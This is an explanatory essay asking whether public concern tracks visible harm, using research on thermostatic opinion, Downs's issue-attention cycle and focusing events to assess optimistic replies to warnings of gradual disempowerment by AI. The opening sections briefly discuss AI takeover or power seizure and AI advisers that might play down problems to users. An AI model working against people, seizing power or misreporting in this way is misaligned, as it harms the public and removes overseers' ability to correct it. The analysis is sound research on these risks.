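# Does public concern rise with visible harm? Thermostatic opinion, focusing events and slow harms

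## The claim that the public will correct harms once it sees them

Public concern is the worry ordinary people express about a problem. Visible harm is damage they can notice and attribute to a cause, directly or through the news. For more than fifty years, political scientists have studied how closely concern follows harm and what governments do when concern rises. Most of their evidence comes from pollution, crime, defence and public spending. This question now matters in arguments about artificial intelligence, because some people answer warnings about slow damage from AI by saying that the public will see it grow and make governments correct it.

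The warnings concern gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, without a takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that these systems serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work instead, that reason for serving people weakens, even if every AI system does what its operator asks. In a plain-language account also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes how the process might begin. A financial firm adopts an AI trading system and beats its rivals, so the rivals adopt one too. Nobody in the story feels a loss of power at this stage, because the early adopters are doing well. Years later, a company's board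 tries to overrule its AI and the share price falls.

### The optimistic reply

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes he labelled very rough, the AI risk researcher Tom Davidson argues for putting off most work on gradual disempowerment. He expects people to understand the problem "much better as it starts to play out" and to respond more effectively than anyone could today. They could also use powerful AI to help, "absent severe misalignment", meaning so long as the AI does not work against them. In the most extreme version, where everybody loses power, he argues that everybody also has a very large incentive to fix the problem. He contrasts this with an attempt by a hostile AI, or a small group of people using AI, to seize power. That danger may become apparent only when it is too late to respond, and powerful opponents will fight the response.

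Davidson's notes also describe some mechanisms. By his count, only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and truthful AI advisers would tell them what was coming. These leaders would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Among the wider public, people exploited by AI products would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Only this last mechanism involves ordinary people reacting to harm they see, and it works by imitation, without any law or regulator.

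Davidson then wrote the best case he could against his own view. The relevant elites might number in the hundreds. They would lose humanity's long-run future but keep their own lives and comforts, so they would have only a weak selfish incentive to act. Most people might prefer AI that plays down the problem, and might hear warnings as attacks on their status. Countries might be unable to verify one another's AI systems and so fail to reach a deal. Davidson found this case more persuasive than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely. He thinks it far more plausible that most people lose power while a small elite keeps it. That outcome undercuts his point about incentives, because the people with the strongest reason to correct the harm would no longer be able to.

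The philosopher Stefan Schubert had made a more general argument nine years earlier in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He proposed that forecasters underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster, an error he named sleepwalk bias. Marx predicted that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution. Others predicted environmental disasters and exhausted resources, or feared that the Y2K bug, a fault in how old software stored dates, would bring down computer systems in 2000. Schubert wrote that in most or all of these cases, a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

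He gave two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will change it. The second is that forecasters shift between predicting what they would bet on and warning about what will happen unless somebody acts, so a warning that leads people to prevent the outcome looks like a failed prediction.

Readers objected that people did sleepwalk into some disasters, citing the First World War, which followed more than a month of diplomacy, and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert replied that he had never denied such cases, only claimed that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens. Another reader offered a stronger law from the cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert didn't accept that either, saying that sleepwalk bias is a *pro tanto* reason for less pessimism, which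 stronger reasons may outweigh. He also warned that optimistic predictions can be self-defeating, just as pessimistic ones can, presumably because people who expect a rescue do less to bring it about.

On 24 April 2016, drawing on the readers' comments, he added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking likelier:

- the catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react
- the people who could act cannot observe it well
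- it is not salient enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns
- conflict or free-riding blocks action
- the problem turns out to be technically harder than people thought

Schubert's example of low salience was climate change. Slow harms, which build up over years without a clear starting moment, are also likely to be hard to observe and low in salience. So are diffuse harms, which are spread thinly over many people with no identifiable group of victims. His argument is therefore weakest for harms like gradual disempowerment, which would be both slow and diffuse.

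The public also plays a smaller part in his examples than the reply needs. Programmers repaired the Y2K bug as paid work for their employers, mostly before it did any damage and with a fixed deadline. That is good evidence that specialists act on a clear warning, but we can learn little from it about how voters react when they notice damage already under way. And the examples are hand-picked. As one reader pointed out, a fair test would need a representative sample of past warnings, including those that people ignored, with serious harm as a result.

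Matthew Barnett applied the same optimism to AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), which criticised "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". He pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, the British government's safety summit, and a statement in which leading scientists warned of extinction. He expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI grew more capable and popular fear grew with it. But Barnett stressed that AI had so far been relatively harmless. The attention he described followed impressive language models and expert warnings, so it shows that concern can come before harm, not that concern rises with harm. The policy response was also reversible, since President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Barnett named long-term value drift, the slow movement of AI systems' values away from human ones, as a problem that society might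 not solve by default.

### "Not necessarily"

Kulveit and colleagues raise the objection themselves: "wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" Their answer is "Not necessarily."

Part of the difficulty is noticing the harm. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. People would easily notice hunger in a wealthy economy, but they might not see their shrinking influence as a harm during a boom, when crime is low, public services are efficient and the usual statistics would still be good. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose new statistics, such as AI's share of GDP counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the share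 of widely consumed content created by humans. If measuring the harm requires new statistics, voters are unlikely to notice it on their own.

The other part is coordination. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on shaping policy and opinion, so the public may become less able to correct the harm as it grows.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose main fear is an abrupt AI takeover, doubt that even a sudden shock would lead the public to correct AI's harms. They discuss the hope for an AI "warning shot" in *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online material for their 2025 book. They think it more likely that no such event comes, that it comes too late, or that the world responds in confused ways.

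### Five links

The optimistic reply sounds like one claim, but it needs five things to happen:

1. The harm is visible.
2. Concern rises as the harm becomes visible.
3. Concern becomes demand for correction.
4. Demand becomes policy.
5. Policy reduces the harm.

Writing the reply out this way shows how much it asks. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the harm becomes visible, and let each later *p* be the probability that a link holds given that the earlier ones have held. The probability that the whole chain holds is then

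*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

If each link is 90 percent likely, the chain holds about 59 percent of the time; at 80 percent, it holds about 33 percent. These numbers are only illustrations. The product measures how reliable the public route is, not the probability that the problem gets fixed, since correction can take other routes. The Y2K repairs, for example, happened almost entirely without public involvement.

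Each of the five links also adds a delay, and together the delays must end before the harm becomes irreversible. A gradual process leaves more time, which supports Davidson's argument. But a slow harm may also lengthen the delays, especially the first, and Davidson does not estimate them.

### Worry, salience and demand

People who make this claim often speak of the public "caring" about a problem. Survey researchers split caring into at least three measurements. Concern is the share of people who say they are worried about a problem. Salience is how important people find an issue compared with others, and pollsters often measure it by asking people to name the country's most important problem. Demand for correction is support for government doing more about a problem than it does now.

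For example, a woman in Ohio may worry a great deal about what is in her tap water but still name the cost of living as the country's most important problem. If asked whether the government does enough about pollution, she may say no, or she may say yes because she has heard that the city is replacing its pipes. Either answer would be consistent with the other two.

National figures show the same split. In the March 2026 survey behind Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low*, 56 percent of American adults worried a great deal about the pollution of drinking water, and 63 percent said the government was doing too little to protect the environment. Yet in that spring's monthly figures from Gallup (2026), 1 percent or fewer named the environment, pollution or climate change as the most important problem. The questions differ in breadth, so the exact size of the gaps means little,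 but wording alone does not explain a gap of more than fifty points.

The measures also move differently over time. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who worry a great deal about global warming rose from 25 percent in 2011 to 44 percent in 2026, yet environmental problems of every kind still drew about 1 percent on the salience question. Demand for correction depends on who governs. Gallup reported in 2025 that the share answering "too little" had passed 60 percent only under Republican presidents, in 1992, in 2006 and from 2018 to 2020, and that its lowest readings all came in the Obama years. Since rivers do not become cleaner just because a Democrat takes office, some of those answers must reflect what people believe the government is doing, or which party they trust to do it.

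### What would count for and against the reply

Three lines of research bear on the chain. In the thermostatic model of opinion, the public wants less of a policy when it gets more of it, and more when it gets less, much as a thermostat turns the heating down in a warm room. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle", in which public interest in a problem rises sharply and then fades, often while the problem remains unsolved. Research on focusing events and policy windows covers when a sudden, rare and harmful event puts an issue on the agenda, and when a problem, a ready solution and political will coincide for long enough to allow change.

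None of the three lines of research covers the whole chain from harm to correction. Thermostatic studies mostly test how public demand and policy affect each other. Downs's cycle is about whether concern lasts. Work on focusing events starts from harm that is already visible, so it cannot show that people would notice a harm without an event.

| Link | Finding that supports the reply | Finding that counts against it |
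|---|---|---|
| The harm is visible | People notice the damage and name its cause while there is still time to reverse it | People's sense of what is normal drifts along with conditions, or prosperity hides the loss |
| Concern rises | Worry follows independent measures of the harm and stays up while the harm lasts | Worry follows news coverage or politicians' signals, or fades while the harm continues |
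| Concern becomes demand | More people say "too little" as the harm worsens under an unchanged policy | Worry rises but answers about government stay put, or move mainly with the party in office |
| Demand becomes policy | Governments act after demand rises, and act less where it does not | Demand stays high for years without action, or policy changes for unrelated reasons |
| Policy reduces the harm | The harm falls further than in similar places without the policy | People relax because a law has passed, while the harm goes on |

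The kind of harm matters in every row. If worry about oil pollution jumps after a tanker runs aground, that supports the second link for sudden, photogenic damage with a named culprit. We still wouldn't know whether worry would have risen if the same amount of oil had leaked from ten thousand car engines over twenty years.

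## How to test whether demand responds to policy and to threat

Since 1973, American pollsters have regularly asked people whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on defence, health, the environment and several other problems. The answers measure demand for correction, and they now cover enough years for researchers to check what makes it rise and fall. Most of this research uses the thermostatic model, which Christopher Wlezien set out formally and tested on American budgets in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995).

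### Where harm enters the model

The model has three quantities. The preferred level, P*, is how much of a policy the public wants. The policy level, P, is how much of it there is. The relative preference, R, is the gap between them:

R = P* − P

A pollster who asks whether the government spends too little is asking about R. People can answer without having a budget in mind. Wlezien thought it would "border on the absurd" to suppose that they had one. He assumed only that some people want more than others, and took the median person's preference as the public's. Comparing one year with the year before gives

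ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

where Δ means "change in". So demand can rise because the public has come to want more of the policy, or because the government has started doing less.

The thermostat is the −ΔP part of the equation. If the government spends more and the public's preferred level of spending (P*) stays the same, R falls; if the government cuts, R rises. Harm plays no part in this mechanism. It increases demand only if it raises P*, and the model includes no theory of when it will. Thermostatic research is evidence of how people react to what their government does, so it doesn't show that the public will push back against a growing harm.

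Suppose the public in each of four towns wants 60 units of cleaning for a polluted lake and the council provides 50, so R starts at 10.

| What happens next | P* | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution grows and people notice | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Pollution stays the same and the council cuts the cleaning | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Pollution grows and people get used to it | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Pollution grows, people notice and the council keeps pace | 70 | 60 | 10 |

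A poll would show the same rise in demand in the town that noticed its pollution and the town that cut its budget. It would also show the same flat line whether people had stopped minding dirty water or the council had dealt with it. To tell these towns apart, a researcher needs to measure both policy and whatever moves P*.

### Wlezien's procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a domain with a clear measure of policy. The federal budget works well because Congress votes a definite sum for each purpose every year.
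2. Compute net support, which is the percentage who say "too little" minus the percentage who say "too much". Between a quarter and a half of respondents chose "about the right amount", and net support shows which way the others leaned.
3. Find a stand-in for P*, since the surveys do not measure it directly.
4. Regress changes on changes. A regression estimates how far net support moves, on average, when one of the other quantities changes and the rest stay still.

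For defence, Wlezien's stand-in was hostility to the Soviet Union. Survey respondents had rated "Russia" on a scale from −5 to 5, and he subtracted the percentage who liked the country from the percentage who disliked it. His measure of policy was the yearly percentage change in defence appropriations after inflation. Appropriations are the sums that Congress authorises, as distinct from outlays, the money that agencies later pay out. Fifteen yearly changes, from 1977 to 1991, gave this result:

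change in net support = 11.53 + 0.66 × (change in net dislike this year) + 0.60 × (change in net dislike last year) − 2.70 × (percentage growth in appropriations)

If hostility does not change in the current or previous year and appropriations only keep up with inflation, net support rises by 11.5 points, so the public seems to want more defence every year by default. With hostility still unchanged, real growth of about 4.3 percent (11.53 ÷ 2.70) cancels that rise. Real growth of 10 percent subtracts 27 points, so net support falls by about 15.

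If net dislike of the Soviet Union rises by 10 points, net support rises by 6.6 points at once and another 6.0 the next year. To keep opinion steady, Congress would have to raise the growth rate by about 2.4 percentage points in the first year and 2.2 in the second, on top of the usual 4.3 percent.

The regression accounts for 84 percent of the variation in the yearly changes, with a typical error of about 7 points. The reaction to policy held up when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases (−2.46), and when he added 1974 to 1976 (−2.26). He found no separate reaction to outlays. People responded to the decision to spend, which came before most of the spending and well before anybody could judge the results. If people respond the same way to policy on a harm, demand may fall when a law passes, whether or not the law works.

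The Soviet threat raised demand by a lot, and for at least two years. That is good evidence that people who feel more threatened want more protection. It is weaker evidence that demand follows real danger, because net dislike is a measure of opinion, not of military strength. The same speeches and news reports could have raised both hostility to the Soviet Union and support for defence spending. The threat was also vivid, since it came from an identifiable country with an army. Wlezien (2003) later noted in *On the Salience of Political Issues* that dislike was low in the mid-1970s and peaked in 1980. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in the last week of 1979, so even here part of the rise in P* may have come from a sudden event.

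### The environment and social programmes

Wlezien ran the same test on five areas of social spending. This time he used people's expectations for business conditions over the next five years as a stand-in for P*, because earlier research had found that Americans want more from government when they are optimistic about the economy. The table shows how many points net support rose or fell for each extra percent of appropriations.

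| Area | Effect of 1 percent more appropriations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | −2.70 | 0.41 |
| Welfare | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Health | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Education | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Big cities | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Environment | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Social areas, reacting to total social appropriations | −0.18 | 0.04 |

The standard error measures how uncertain each estimate is, and the true value probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. For the environment, that range is −0.17 to 0.15, which allows for a weak reaction but not one like the reaction to defence.

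Welfare was the only social area where public opinion clearly responded to the area's own budget. When Wlezien used total spending on all five areas instead, a 10 percent increase lowered net support in each area by 1.8 points. He suggested that people had heard that President Reagan was cutting "social programs" but not which ones.

The regression behind the environmental figure relates demand to the environmental budget and to expected business conditions. It has no measure of pollution, so it cannot show whether dirtier air or water would have raised P*. The budget is also a poor measure of environmental policy, much of which consists of rules whose costs fall on companies. People could have kept track of those rules and still known nothing about appropriations.

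In the same study, when hostility to the Soviet Union raised the preferred level of defence spending, net support fell in all five social areas, including the environment, by about one point for every ten that defence gained. Greater support for social spending did not change demand for defence. The trade-off is small, but it suggests that an alarming enemy can reduce demand for action on slow harms.

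### Putting the harm itself into the test

The optimistic reply needs a different regression, with an independent measure of damage in place of an opinion:

change in net support = a + b × (change in the harm) − c × (change in policy)

If b is clearly above zero, demand rises with the harm even when policy doesn't change. If b is close to zero, the harm has little or no effect on demand, even if people react strongly to policy (a large c).

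Jennings, Farrall and colleagues (2017), in *Penal Populism and the Public Thermostat*, came close to this design in a study of crime in Britain. They used the crime rate to stand in for P* and contrasted this with Wlezien's focus on changes in P. No single poll question had run long enough, so they combined more than 2,000 poll results from 1938 to 2013 into one measure of how punitive the public was. They compared it with recorded crime each year from 1970 to 2013, and with people's own reports of being victims each month from 2001 to 2013. They concluded that punitiveness follows the crime rate both up and down.

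This is the best support for the reply in the thermostatic literature, because police and victim reports measure the harm separately from public opinion about punishment. But crime is unusually easy to see. It has identifiable victims, official statistics and constant news coverage, and a burgled household can recognize the harm without an expert. The result shows that demand can follow a harm under those conditions.

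The timing is less encouraging, because demand for punishment took more than a decade to follow the fall in crime. Crime in Britain had been falling since the 1990s, but the sociologist Matteo Tiratelli reports in *Sixty years of public opinion about crime and punishment* that punitiveness started to drop only after 2010. Fear of crime fell sooner, by 40 percent from 2001 onwards, so concern seems to have changed years before demand did. Demand might rise faster than it falls, since bad news spreads easily. If it doesn't, a delay of that length could use up much of the time available to correct a slow harm.

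### What people have to know

In *The Thermostatic Model*, a chapter of *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien (2009) say that for the public to respond to policy, people must get information about it, make sense of it and adjust their preferences to it. Few people read appropriations bills, so the news is the obvious source of that information. In *Policy, the Media, and the Public* (2022), they found that news coverage is a critical link between what the government spends and what the public wants.

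In the Niskanen Center interview *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Stuart Soroka explained how he and his colleagues measured news coverage. They collected stories going back to 1980 from 17 newspapers and six television stations, and searched them for sentences containing a word for a policy area, a word for budgets and a word for up or down. "Congress votes to raise military spending" would count as one upward sentence for defence. For each year, they subtracted the number of downward sentences from the number of upward ones to get a signal, which they compared with the actual change in spending. The program misclassified many sentences, but the errors mostly cancelled out across tens of thousands of sentences a year, and a second method that learned from human readers produced nearly the same signal.

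Wlezien and Soroka (2022) report in *Media Coverage Isn't as Bad as You Might Think* that news coverage tracked spending on defence, welfare and health fairly well, but did not track spending on education or the environment. Soroka told the interviewer that every outlet was "doing a pretty bad job" on the environment. People may therefore have had no way to follow the environmental budget, which could explain why Wlezien found no reaction to it in 1995.

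Soroka and Wlezien had expected people to update each year on the latest change, but found that opinion often follows signals that have built up over several years. This helps somewhat with slow problems, because a steady series of reports can move demand without any dramatic story, but it also adds another delay. The signal may be harder to read where two levels of government share a problem, and *Federalism and Public Responsiveness to Policy* (Wlezien and Soroka 2010) suggests that the public's reaction may be far weaker in federal systems.

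All of this concerns news about spending, but news about damage can follow a different pattern. If newspapers covered every oil spill and ignored the clean-up budget, harm would raise demand, but action would not lower it again because few people would hear of it. If they reported the budget but not the damage, demand would still respond to spending as the thermostatic model predicts, but the damage would not change P*.

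### Reacting to the president instead of the policy

Some political scientists doubt that people follow policy at all. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) analysed 27 series of American opinion, each at least 40 years long. They argue that people need to know only that Democrats want government to do more, that Republicans want it to do less, and which party holds the White House. From this, people infer that policy is moving left under a Democrat and right under a Republican, and their own opinions shift in the opposite direction. Atkinson and colleagues call this the implied thermostat.

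*Beyond the Thermostat*, an earlier working paper by Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, showed how large a swing this could produce. In a hypothetical case, policy runs on a scale from 0 to 100, with the Democrats at 30 and the Republicans at 70. A third of voters sit to the left of both parties, a third between them and a third to the right of both. Under a Democratic president, only the left-hand third wants government to do more. When a Republican takes over and moves policy to 70, the middle third also wants more. Support for "more" jumps from 33 percent to 67 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. A researcher looking for the effects of a growing harm over the same years could easily attribute the jump to that harm.

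Coggins and colleagues measure how opinion moves each year relative to the president's party. Among 21 issues that regularly divide the parties, opinion moved away from the president on 20, and about half of those results were statistically significant. On the environment, it moved away by about 0.4 points a year, too little to distinguish from chance. On ten issues where the parties seldom disagree, such as science, Social Security and public lands, they found no significant movement away from the president. If they are right, thermostatic opinion will not raise concern about a harm on which the parties have no settled positions.

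The test contains no measure of policy, however, so it cannot separate a reaction to a president's party from a reaction to what that president does. Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, put both into one regression. They were asking why demand for different kinds of social spending tends to rise and fall together, and considered four explanations:

- the public's preferred levels rise and fall together
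- budgets in the different areas move together, and people react to each one
- people react to total social spending
- people react to the party of the president

Using data on education, the environment, health and welfare from 1976 to 2019, they found support for all of these except the reaction to separate budgets. An extra $100 billion in total social spending, in 2012 dollars, lowered net support by about 2.1 points. A Democratic president lowered it by about 3.1 points, the same effect as an extra $146 billion of spending. Adding the president's party to the regression only slightly weakened the effect of spending, so people were not simply reacting to party labels. Some of the party effect may be a reaction to laws and executive orders that budgets don't capture.

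Demand for environmental protection responded to total social spending and to the president's party. The response to the president's party fits the partisan pattern in Gallup's readings. Neither response depends on the state of the environment. For example, demand for protecting rivers can fall because Congress has spent more on hospitals.

The preferred level also changed, and GDP was the best predictor of it that Van Hauwaert and colleagues had. As GDP grew, people wanted more social spending, including on the environment. Prosperity might therefore raise demand for protection even while it makes some losses harder to notice. By the same logic, a harm that also slowed the economy could weaken demand for protection when people most needed it.

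The party account also has failures, including a recent one described in Good Authority's *Americans are in an unusually liberal fiscal policy mood*. Americans usually grow more conservative under a Democratic president, so they are in a conservative mood when a Republican takes over. That did not happen on taxing and spending when Donald Trump followed Joe Biden.

### Opinion that trends instead of correcting

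On a few issues, opinion has moved in one direction for decades. Coggins and colleagues found that support for racial equality rose by about 3.5 points a decade between 1947 and 2010. Support for women's equality rose by 4.4 points a decade, and support for gay equality by 6.8, over somewhat shorter periods. Governments were extending rights in the same years. Thermostatic response alone would have reduced demand for further rights, but demand kept growing, so P* was rising at least as fast as P.

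Part of the rise in support for women's equality came from people changing their minds, and part from younger generations replacing older ones. On a seven-point scale, 21 percent of Americans born before about 1895 chose the strongest statement of women's equality, compared with 70 percent of those born in 1991 or later. Support also grew within each generation, by about 0.6 points a year.

These trends are encouraging because they show that demand for action on a slow harm can build for decades and survive a change of government. But the growth was slow, and each case had an organised movement and a group of people who could say what was being done to them. A diffuse harm, by definition, has no such group. Generational change could even reduce demand, if younger people have known only the damaged conditions they grew up in.

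Such trends do not always last, either. Democracy Fund's *Pushed and Pulled* reports that opinion on race and immigration may have begun to move against the party in the White House, as opinion on spending does.

### How the test can mislead

Several problems can make these regressions look more conclusive than they are:

- The series are short. Wlezien's defence result estimates four numbers from fifteen years, and those years contain only one great military build-up. Longer series help only if the public goes on behaving in the same way, and it may not. Wlezien found no sign in 1995 that the president's party explained the reaction to policy, whereas later studies did find a party effect.
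- Stand-ins for P* can be poor or go out of date. The survey behind the measure of Soviet threat stopped asking about Russia in 1994. In his 2003 paper, Wlezien carried that year's value forward to 2000, so for six years the measured threat could not change, whatever happened in the world.
- Things that grow together are hard to separate. GDP and total social spending have a correlation of 0.95 in the data that Van Hauwaert and colleagues used, and the effect of each appears only when the regression includes the other. Any harm that builds up steadily will raise the same difficulty, since it will rise alongside the economy, the population and much else.
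- Averaging polls over a year can hide the reaction. Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett had found no reaction to defence policy in 1992. Wlezien traced this partly to their combining all of a year's polls, although people had mostly reacted to the next year's budget by December, soon after Congress passed it.
- The survey question names no price. People can ask for more spending on everything without accepting higher taxes, so "too little" may mean less than it seems to.
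- People may answer a question about policy by thinking about results. Wlezien suspected in 2003 that people more often object to outcomes than to policies. Someone who says that the government spends too little on the environment may really be complaining about the local river. Net support would then pick up harm more directly than the model assumes, and a researcher could not tell from the answers which of the two people had in mind.
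- The party in power can pass for policy. AAC&U, an association of American colleges, points to Gallup's polling on immigration. The share of Americans calling it a good thing was at a ten-year low in 2024 and at a record high in 2025. But the president, the policy and the news about enforcement had all changed within that year, so the swing fits almost any theory. Trade is a slightly cleaner case. Good Authority's *On trade, public opinion is already moving away from Trump* (2025) found the shift in polling from early February, only weeks after the inauguration, when few people could have felt the effects of any new tariff.

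## How to tell a lasting rise in concern from a passing one

Rising concern can correct a slow harm only if it lasts about as long as the correction takes, which may be decades. Anthony Downs doubted that American attention lasts anything like so long. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) quotes at length, he argued that most major domestic problems go through his issue-attention cycle, which has five stages:

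1. Pre-problem. A harmful condition exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but most people pay it little attention.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic series of events, or something else, suddenly makes the public aware of the problem, and people feel confident that society can solve it soon.
3. Realising the cost. People gradually learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and large sacrifices.
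4. Gradual decline. Intense interest ebbs, and another issue takes its place.
5. Post-problem. The issue gets much less attention than at its peak, with occasional revivals.

Downs traced the enthusiasm that accompanies public alarm partly to American politics, in which the public presses leaders to claim that they can solve every problem. He also thought that Americans tended to see obstacles to progress as external to the structure of their society, which would mean people could remove them without giving anything up.

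People lose that belief when they learn what solving the problem would require. One of Downs's examples is smog, much of which comes from cars that millions of people buy to get around. Once people see that the harm comes from an arrangement that benefits them, some get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. Most people feel some mixture of the three. By then, the public is usually discovering another problem, which has the advantage of being new.

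News organisations speed up the decline. According to *A visibilidade de desastres ecológicos no século XXI* (Fortunato and Penteado, 2018), Downs thought that the media switch to a new problem once they notice that the old one is threatening many people and boring even more. *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?* (Hulme, 2022) gives a possible example. Sky News launched a daily climate show in April 2021, ahead of a UN climate conference, and about a year later moved it from 8.30 in the evening to 3.30 in the afternoon. Viewers may have lost interest in the climate, or they may have wanted news of the war in Ukraine, which had begun in February 2022.

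Downs also thought that public perception of most domestic "crises" reflects this cycle more than it reflects real conditions, and that conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than afterwards. His examples were racism, poverty and malnutrition. If he was right, the public stays calm through the worst of the damage, so the second link in the optimistic reply is weak. Something other than public pressure must then have started the improvement.

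But he gave examples rather than measurements. He also named recent, easily noticed deterioration as the most obvious reason Americans had begun to worry about the environment. Both claims can be true if people react only after damage becomes visible and the strength of their reaction depends mostly on other things.

### Which problems fade

Downs did not expect every problem to go through the cycle. He thought that the ones that do usually have three traits to some degree:

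- Most people suffer much less from the problem than some minority does. That minority may number in the millions, but it is usually under 15 percent of the population.
- The arrangements that cause the suffering bring significant benefits to a majority, or to a powerful minority.
- The problem is not exciting, or has stopped being so. Interest in the problems behind the big-city riots of the 1960s fell sharply once the riots left the nightly news.

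A slow harm is likely to be unexciting from the start. A diffuse harm is harder to place, because it affects nearly everyone, whereas Downs described problems that hurt a minority. But the minority mattered to Downs because it meant most people did not suffer directly enough to keep their minds on the problem, and that is equally true when a harm is spread so thinly that nobody suffers much.

By 1972, Anthony Downs thought, concern about the environment was already starting to decline. He expected it to fade altogether eventually, but not soon, for five reasons. Pollution, especially of the air, was more visible and threatening than most social problems. It threatened almost everybody. People could blame it on a small group of rich and powerful villains. A new industry was making money by cleaning it up. Finally, "improving the environment" was so vague that groups with different aims could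 all campaign for it.

Fortunato and Penteado judge that Downs's forecast failed, since environmental questions were still in the news and on the political agenda more than four decades later. But a forecast of "not soon" has no date, so hardly any outcome could disprove it. Downs's reasons are more useful than his forecast. He thought five things kept people interested in pollution, and a gradual harm with no visible damage and nobody obvious to blame would lack two of them.

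### Whether attention follows real conditions

In *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973), G. Ray Funkhouser compared news coverage of the major issues of the 1960s with public opinion and the realities behind those issues, and challenged the assumption that the media provide a useful picture of what is "really" going on. His companion article, *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s* (1973), concludes that prominent issues did not necessarily deserve their coverage when they got it. That supports Downs, although "deserve" involves a judgement. Early reporting on a growing problem will look excessive compared with that year's damage, but it may still be the most useful reporting there is.

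A later comparison has the same difficulty. *Misrepresentation of health risks by mass media* counts American media reports in 2003 on six health hazards and compares them with deaths. The hazards that killed more people got less coverage. SARS and bioterrorism, both new threats, together killed fewer than a dozen people but generated more than 100,000 reports, far more than smoking and physical inactivity, familiar and slow harms that killed nearly a million. But SARS might have killed many more people if health officials had not contained it, so the death count understates how much it mattered.

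The evidence on pollution avoids part of this problem because it concerns one harm over time. Dunlap, Lutzenhiser and Rosa, in *Understanding environmental problems*, report that pollution in past decades sometimes became severe without causing much public concern. More recently, attention to problems such as air pollution varied a lot while measured pollution changed very little.

News coverage can also surge without a rise in public concern. In September 2000, campaigners found StarLink, a genetically modified corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Kraft Foods recalled the shells nationwide, other companies recalled millions of boxes of similar products, and press attention to plant biotechnology reached a historic high. Yet public concern stayed minimal, according to Nisbet and Huge's *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (2006).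 They partly attribute this to that year's disputed presidential election, which overshadowed the story.

### Whether the stages come in order

StarLink is a warning about the tests of the cycle, because many of them count newspaper articles and not worried people. Fortunato and Penteado review several:

- Petersen found that coverage of international terrorism in the *New York Times* from 2001 to 2007 fitted the five stages.
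- McComas and Shanahan found cycles in American newspaper coverage of climate change between 1980 and 1995, and stressed the dramatic stories that journalists build around an issue.
- Thøgersen studied coverage of organic food in Denmark's largest newspaper from 1996 to 2002. He accepted the general idea of the cycle but concluded that time had refuted what Downs said about the environment.
- Daw and colleagues followed 20 years of Canadian newspaper coverage of drug funding, an issue that seemed to have all three of Downs's traits. Discovery, learning the cost and decline happened at the same time instead of one after another.

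Howlett went further and wrote that empirical studies had found no evidence of such cycles. Fortunato and Penteado reject that claim because some studies did find evidence. So the rise and fall of news coverage seems well supported, but the order of the stages does not. In a 2015 assessment of Downs's article, Gupta and Jenkins-Smith discuss the criticisms that he proposed too many stages and that he neglected how new institutions can sustain attention and how linked issues can raise or suppress it.

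Holt and Barkemeyer (2012) found that coverage of climate change went through repeated cycles, whereas coverage of sustainable development rose in steps and did not return to its earlier low levels. In *AIDS in the 1980s*, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) set out to explain how a problem can stay important in the media for years, when almost every observer said the media had a short attention span.

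Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define an issue. Fortunato and Penteado argue that Downs never defined the word and switched between air pollution, ecology and the quality of the environment. They offer a narrower example that does fit his account. When São Paulo ran short of water in 2014, television news heavily covered the emergency reserve at the bottom of the city's Cantareira reservoirs, but this coverage had nearly stopped by the second half of 2015. Researchers will find a passing concern if they study "the Cantareira reserve" and a lasting one if they study "the environment". Both findings can be right, since a long-lived concern may consist of many short ones.

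The cause of a decline matters too. Nisbet and Huge draw on the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, who argued in 1988 that newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas can handle only a limited number of problems at once, so a new problem pushes out an old one. Surveys can test this explanation against Downs's. If people turn away because they are bored or discouraged, as Downs argued, worry should fall along with salience. If a new problem has displaced the old one, only salience should fall.

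### What outlasts attention

Downs wrote that the agencies, programmes and policies people create while public interest is intense almost always persist after it fades. The problem may also recapture public interest from time to time, or become attached to a later problem. He therefore thought that problems that have been through the cycle get more attention and effort on average than problems the public has yet to discover.

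His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which led the American War on Poverty and was still running when he wrote. A successor agency replaced it in 1975, so the office was a poor choice. But Head Start, the preschool programme it started, outlived it by decades.

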